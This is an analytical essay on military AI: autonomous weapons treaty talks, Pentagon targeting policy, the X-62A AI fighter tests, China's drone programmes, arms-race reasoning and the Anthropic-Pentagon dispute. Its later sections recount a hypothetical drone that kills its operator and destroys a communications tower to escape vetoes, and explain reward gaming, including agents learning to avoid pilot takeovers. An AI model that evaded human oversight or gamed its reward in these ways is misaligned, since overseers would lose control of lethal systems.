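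Air combat is a reasonable place to permit more autonomy, if anywhere is. The danger is that officials will use confidence gained there to justify autonomy in other missions. In one discussion, Kendall moved from dogfights to riflemen on a range and police at traffic stops while defending letting AI decide "who to kill".

### The treaty and the Geneva talks

Supporters of a treaty mostly want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It recommends that states allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. States would also limit where, for how long and on what scale these weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision with time to intervene and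 switch them off.

An AI fighter that attacked only enemy jets might pass the test on targets. It would have more trouble with predictability, where pilots trained by machine learning are weakest. The requirement for timely human intervention would also be hard to meet, since, according to Kendall, such intervention loses fights. Much would depend on whether calling the jet off between attacks counted as timely.

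The American position has moved in UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the United States was among 152 states that voted for a resolution on the urgent need to address these weapons, while four voted against. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a resolution that looked ahead to treaty negotiations, which 156 states supported.

The Assembly cannot make a treaty binding by voting for it, and the main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. American and Russian delegates pressed for changes to an expert group's text over about 15 hours in early September 2026. The group dropped the requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably", according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового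 ШІ* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post investigation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), based on the same investigation, reports that the delegates also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

The convention's review conference followed from 16 to 21 November. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept it. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

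The conference ended with an agreement to draw up, by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian). Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. In his account, Russia was the final obstacle, although the United States had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. States that want binding rules could still negotiate them outside the convention, as others did with landmines, but the countries most likely to build AI fighters might not join.

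### The assurances after Kendall

Pete Hegseth made a stronger promise than Kendall. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April 2026, Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether he could guarantee a human in the loop for any targeting decision made with AI. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told the committee. "AI is not making lethal decisions." The Verge's *Pete Hegseth goes out of his way to call Anthropic CEO* reports that he focused on the head of Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

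No public evidence shows that Hegseth's statement was false in the narrow sense. In the Iran war, according to Lyngaas, AI tools flagged potential targets and commanders decided whether to strike. Officials also describe as human control nearly the reverse arrangement, which would suit a dogfight better, where a person picks the enemy and the software decides when to fire.

Human approval may involve little scrutiny. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is about one target every 17 seconds. Officers may have longer than that to review each target, because many people share the work and processing a target does not mean striking it.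 Still, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

A Pentagon official told CNN that under the 2023 directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which goes further than the written policy supports. If human review of AI-selected targets were as settled a practice as Hegseth suggested, the United States would have given up little by accepting it in Geneva. A government may follow a practice without wanting a legal duty to continue it, but without that duty the promise is easier to withdraw.

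Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the Pentagon had quietly approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April, the month of Hegseth's testimony. Under the existing rules, a human operator starts each action. Under the new version, AI could start certain steps with a person supervising, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The Pentagon replied that its AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets.

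*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer by the company SoftwareSeni, concludes that commanders will now monitor strikes that AI has initiated, with perhaps seconds to veto them. That is more than Amoussou's account supports. "Certain steps" could mean searching for a target or ordering another look at it, which would not change who decides to strike. The department has not published the doctrine, so outsiders can't tell which steps it covers. Even on the milder reading, the doctrine moves people from starting the process to watching it, which is the direction Kendall predicted in 2023.

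On 30 September, Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces under a four-star commander (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation from Congress, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for nominating the commander. According to the memo, the Secretary could delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

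The plan does not in itself remove people from decisions to fire, and many of the drones may have human operators. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department. However, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly and at scale, and the more drones it fields, the more each supervisor will have to watch. The milestones reported from the memo cover the commander, robotics career fields and talks with Congress, but not how many weapons one person may oversee.

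## Do the flights support fears of an arms race and of AI that escapes human intent?

Much of the pressure to field uncrewed forces quickly comes from what American officials believe about China. "It's a security risk not to have it," Frank Kendall said of AI-flown aircraft after his ride in May 2024. The Associated Press report, published by KSL as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, gives the reasoning. Crewed fighters are expensive, and better air defences and electronic warfare have made them more vulnerable. China's air force was on course to outnumber the American one and was also acquiring armed drones. Cheaper jets flown by AI could attack an enemy's defences first without risking pilots. The test pilots at Edwards knew they might be training their own replacements, but said they would not want to face AI-controlled aircraft unless the United States had some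 too.

This argument requires only that China could build such aircraft sooner than the United States could respond, even if China is far behind now. How urgent it is depends on what China has actually done.

### What China has flown

The X-62A's operators told the AP that no other country had a jet like it, in which software learned in a simulator, was tested in flight and then learned from the flight data. The AP also reported "no indication" that China had found a way to run tests outside a simulator.

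The claim about China was already wrong. More than a year earlier, South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* described a real dogfight between two small fixed-wing drones. An onboard AI flew one, and a human pilot on the ground flew the other remotely. The human dived to lure the AI into the ground and slowed suddenly to make it overshoot, but neither trick worked, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds. Huang Juntao of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a military institute, led the project. His team submitted its paper in October 2022, so the drones had fought before an AI agent first flew the X-62A that December.

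Small drones are a much easier test, since a crash costs little and nobody is on board. So the operators' claim about a full-size jet still holds, at least for China. Chen, a reporter at the same newspaper, also wrote that the United States had started testing AI in air combat before China did.

China's simulator work followed much the same course as DARPA's. Janes described a contest in which Fang Guoyu, an experienced Chinese pilot, beat an AI opponent at first, found it harder as the system learned, and eventually could not defeat it. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) covered a system that predicts an opponent's next move from the motion of the aircraft's control surfaces. The headline went far beyond the claims of the researchers, who stressed that they had built the system to improve fire control, not for fully autonomous strikes.

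More recent evidence mostly concerns airframes. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed four of the five types of collaborative combat aircraft it appears to be developing, according to the analyst Michael Dahm in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*. State media said the more advanced drones would be able to strike without human guidance. One design, carried past the crowd on a truck, was about as big as China's crewed J-10, according to TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade*. Observers called it an "unmanned air superiority fighter". According to FlightGlobal's summary, the Pentagon's report on China that December referred to an "ambition" to control drones with AI.

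In November 2026 China publicised the first live-fire strike by its GJ-11 stealth drone and showed it working with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*. But Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) credits the hit to two human drone operators. On 4 December Fan and Liang (2026), in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, described a stealth fighter, shown at the Zhuhai air show as a set of models, with crewed and uncrewed versions, one of which could lead several of the other.

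None of these accounts describes a learned agent flying a full-size Chinese fighter against a crewed one. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because China chooses what to reveal. The United States probably leads in this kind of flight test, but it has no monopoly on the technology. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing announced that an AI agent had flown a Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat against another Gripen.

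### How beliefs drive a race

Suppose two air forces each have to choose between testing an AI fighter thoroughly and rushing it into service. Each values the outcome at 3 if both test thoroughly, 2 if only it rushes, 1 if both rush, and 0 if only its rival rushes. An air force that thinks its rival is 70% likely to test thoroughly expects 2.1 from testing (0.7 × 3) and 1.7 from rushing (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1), so it tests. If it lowers that estimate to 30% and its aims stay the same, it expects 0.9 from testing and 1.3 from rushing, so it rushes.

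If rushing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each side would do better by rushing whatever it believed, and only an agreement that both could verify would help. Which version is closer to reality depends on how useful a badly tested fighter is. A jet that crashes or attacks its own side is a liability, so air forces have selfish reasons to catch gross failures, but weaker reasons to look for rare failures or those that mainly hurt civilians.

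Countries can only guess poorly at what a rival's software does. A satellite photo of a drone on a runway doesn't show whether two operators or a program will choose its targets, and a software update could change the answer overnight. The Air Force keeps the X-62A's win/loss record secret, so Chinese planners have to guess at it. Pessimists in each country can also treat the other's publicity as evidence. Huang's team held that research on AI pilots began in the United States but that China had caught up quickly. On the American side, Kendall concluded that "we have to run fast".

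An arms race would give an air force a reason to do more flight tests. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told the AP that until the software flies, "it's all guesswork", and that slow testing delays useful systems. But a race would put at risk the tests that delay a weapon without making it fight better, such as checks on whether it can recognise an airliner, or retests of an agent that engineers have just revised. The Pentagon's directive already lets the Deputy Secretary waive senior review for "urgent military need", and officials could easily treat a rival's announcement as such a need.

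The time allowed for decisions could also shrink. If one side's jets fire without waiting for approval, the other side will miss shots while it waits, and its commanders will want to drop the requirement. The worst case might come before any war, while both sides' jets are patrolling the same stretch of sea. One program could classify a close pass as an attack and fire, the other could fire back, and several aircraft might be down before either government had heard about the first.

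The X-62A campaign was cautious and gives little support to either fear. It is more likely to contribute to an arms race through publicity, since the Air Force invited reporters to watch its Secretary make what the AP called "a public statement of confidence".

### The Replicator letter and the reply to it

Campaigners had made the arms-race argument a little earlier about Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years, largely to counter China's advantage in numbers. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that such systems were "not synonymous" with weapons and had many other uses. In 2024 the watchdog group Public Citizen and 13 other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and Win Without War, wrote to her and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asking for a clearer answer. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Urged to Just Say No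 to AI-Powered Killer Robots* reports that the groups warned that the "mere ambiguity" of the American position risked a "catastrophic arms race".

The groups wanted the Pentagon to renounce autonomous weapons, or at least promise that Replicator would not use them. They argued that software on a battlefield faces conditions nobody programmed it for, and that swarms are worse because networked systems affect each other unpredictably. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, went further than the letter and said the ambiguity "essentially ensures" an arms race.

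Weissman overstated the effect of ambiguity. It does encourage a rival to assume the worst, but a promise about one programme would have reassured Beijing only if Beijing believed it, and the Pentagon's written policy openly allows autonomous weapons. The letter's point about swarms is stronger, and the X-62A flights provide no evidence against it because they involved only one AI-controlled aircraft at a time.

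The usual reply is that restraint by one side brings no safety. If the United States gave up AI fighters and China did not, American pilots would still face them, which is what the Edwards pilots feared. This is a good reason not to abandon the technology alone, but a much weaker one for skipping tests or refusing limits that bind both sides. An air force can build an AI fighter, withhold it until the evidence is good, and offer to negotiate over which targets it may attack. Delay would hurt that air force if war came first, so the reply also has some force against very slow testing. How much depends on how far ahead the rival is, which is easy to misjudge, as the AP's mistake about Chinese flight tests shows.

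### The rogue drone

A story told by an Air Force officer linked the service's fighter work to the fear that AI might escape human intent. In May 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account, he described a simulation in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it missed out on points when the operator refused permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. When the trainers took points away for that, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

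The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run it and did not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The society noted that Hamilton had helped to develop the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system and was by then involved in flight tests of robot F-16s that could dogfight. He spoke after the X-62A's first AI flights but before its first dogfights against a crewed jet. He also warned the conference that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected strategies, so his story was part of an argument for caution from someone who was helping to build the technology.

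Stop Killer Robots' *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone* acknowledged the correction but held that the episode "nevertheless shows" an urgent need for international law and meaningful human control. An invented outcome can't show that need, though it can illustrate a danger. The campaign's remedy would not remove the danger in this story, because the operator already had to approve every strike, and the drone's designers had rewarded it in a way that made the operator's veto an obstacle.

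### When the score and the aim come apart

Researchers call the underlying problem reward misspecification. An agent trained by trial and error learns to do whatever earns the most points, and the points only approximate what its designers want. A dogfight provides a simple example.

Suppose an agent is behind an opponent who cannot shake it off, with 60 seconds of the bout left. The designers want a quick kill. To help the agent learn, they award 1 point for each second the opponent spends in the agent's weapon engagement zone and 20 points for a kill, which ends the bout. An agent that shoots after 5 seconds earns 25 points. One that keeps the opponent in the zone and shoots in the last second earns about 80. Training will therefore favour an agent that kills as late as it can, which in a real war would give the enemy's wingman a minute to arrive.

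Raising the reward for a kill to 100 points doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because the agent earns 105 points for shooting after 5 seconds and about 160 for shooting in the last second. A better scheme gives the agent 10 points once for reaching the position, takes them back if it loses the position, and deducts 1 point per second, so that an early kill earns 105 points and a late one earns 50.

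Even that scheme does not account for collisions. In the 2020 simulator contest, Heron's agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to practise in training because the aircraft could collide. The rules made such attacks a good way to win, so the agent used them. The X-62A agent that closed in too aggressively for a gun shot is a milder example. In both cases people watching could see the problem, and in the second the engineers corrected it.

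Hamilton's drone could not learn to attack its operator and the tower from a badly designed score alone. Its simulator would also have to include them as things the drone could hit, and the drone would have to try hitting them, or predict the result, often enough to discover that this raised its score. The published descriptions don't suggest that the simulator used to train the X-62A's agents included a safety pilot or a switch for disengaging the AI. An agent trained in a simulator without them has no way to learn to resist being switched off.

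This could change if engineers trained later versions on flights in which a pilot's takeover ended the bout and lowered the agent's score. The agent would then learn to avoid takeovers. It might do so by flying more safely, or by finding dangerous manoeuvres that pilots don't notice in time.

### What the flights can reveal about it

Flying the real aircraft is a good way to find behaviour that depends on errors in the simulator. A manoeuvre that wins only because the simulated jet turns better than the real one will fail in the air. Test pilots can also spot tactics that score well but make no military sense.

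The flights are much less useful for finding rare failures. If all 21 test flights to September 2023 had gone perfectly and had been independent trials of a single program, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 13% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the engineers kept revising the agents, so each version made fewer flights. The aircraft also had hard-coded safety limits. When a separate program keeps it above 10,000 feet, its flights provide little information about what the agent would do without that floor.

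The dogfights also left out most of the decisions in which a wrong objective would be deadly, including whether a target was hostile and whether to obey an order to break off. An enemy would look for weaknesses that two weeks of friendly dogfights would be unlikely to expose. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered. The losing program had learned by playing against itself, as dogfighting agents do, and had a weakness that its ordinary opponents never exploited.

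Very few named commentators seem to have connected the X-62A with the risk of AI escaping human intent. Hamilton comes closest, but he was speaking about autonomous systems in general. The experts whom the AP mentioned were worried that AI might one day drop bombs without consulting anyone, which could happen even if the software worked exactly as its designers meant. Gray's remark about guesswork is relevant to both fears because it is an expert's admission that success in a simulator proves little. The silence of AI-safety writers is reasonable because a small program that flies one aircraft, with a pilot ready to switch it off, is poor evidence about systems that can make their own plans.

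### Anthropic's refusal

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of reliability for a different kind of AI, the models behind the leading chatbots. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, the most. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using Claude reportedly made officials fear that the company would try to restrict that use.

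Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

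Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon held that it should decide which lawful uses to make of software it had bought, and that a supplier's restrictions could interrupt an operation. A company that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse a use it thinks unsafe, and an elected government has good reason not to let a contractor set its weapons policy. But neither reason explains why a customer who dislikes the terms should need to do more than buy elsewhere.

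Other companies accepted the Pentagon's wording. xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI says its agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This protection is limited because department policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

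The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the measures before her "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) notes that the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

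Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems for now, but it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

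The dispute was about what uses would be permitted in the future. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon.

Amodei's doubts do not apply directly to the X-62A's agents, which are a different technology. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. It may state falsehoods fluently, misread an instruction or follow one that an enemy has hidden in a document. A dogfighting agent takes in a short list of numbers, not documents or verbal orders, and turns them into control movements many times a second. Engineers can put hard limits on nearly everything it does. Its typical failures come from badly designed scoring in training, an inaccurate simulator or an opponent unlike those it trained against.

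The doubts would become relevant if someone combined a language model with a narrow flying agent. A future uncrewed fighter might use the model to interpret a commander's order or pick a target from intelligence reports, and the agent to fly. If the model made a mistake, the agent could perform flawlessly and still attack the wrong aircraft.
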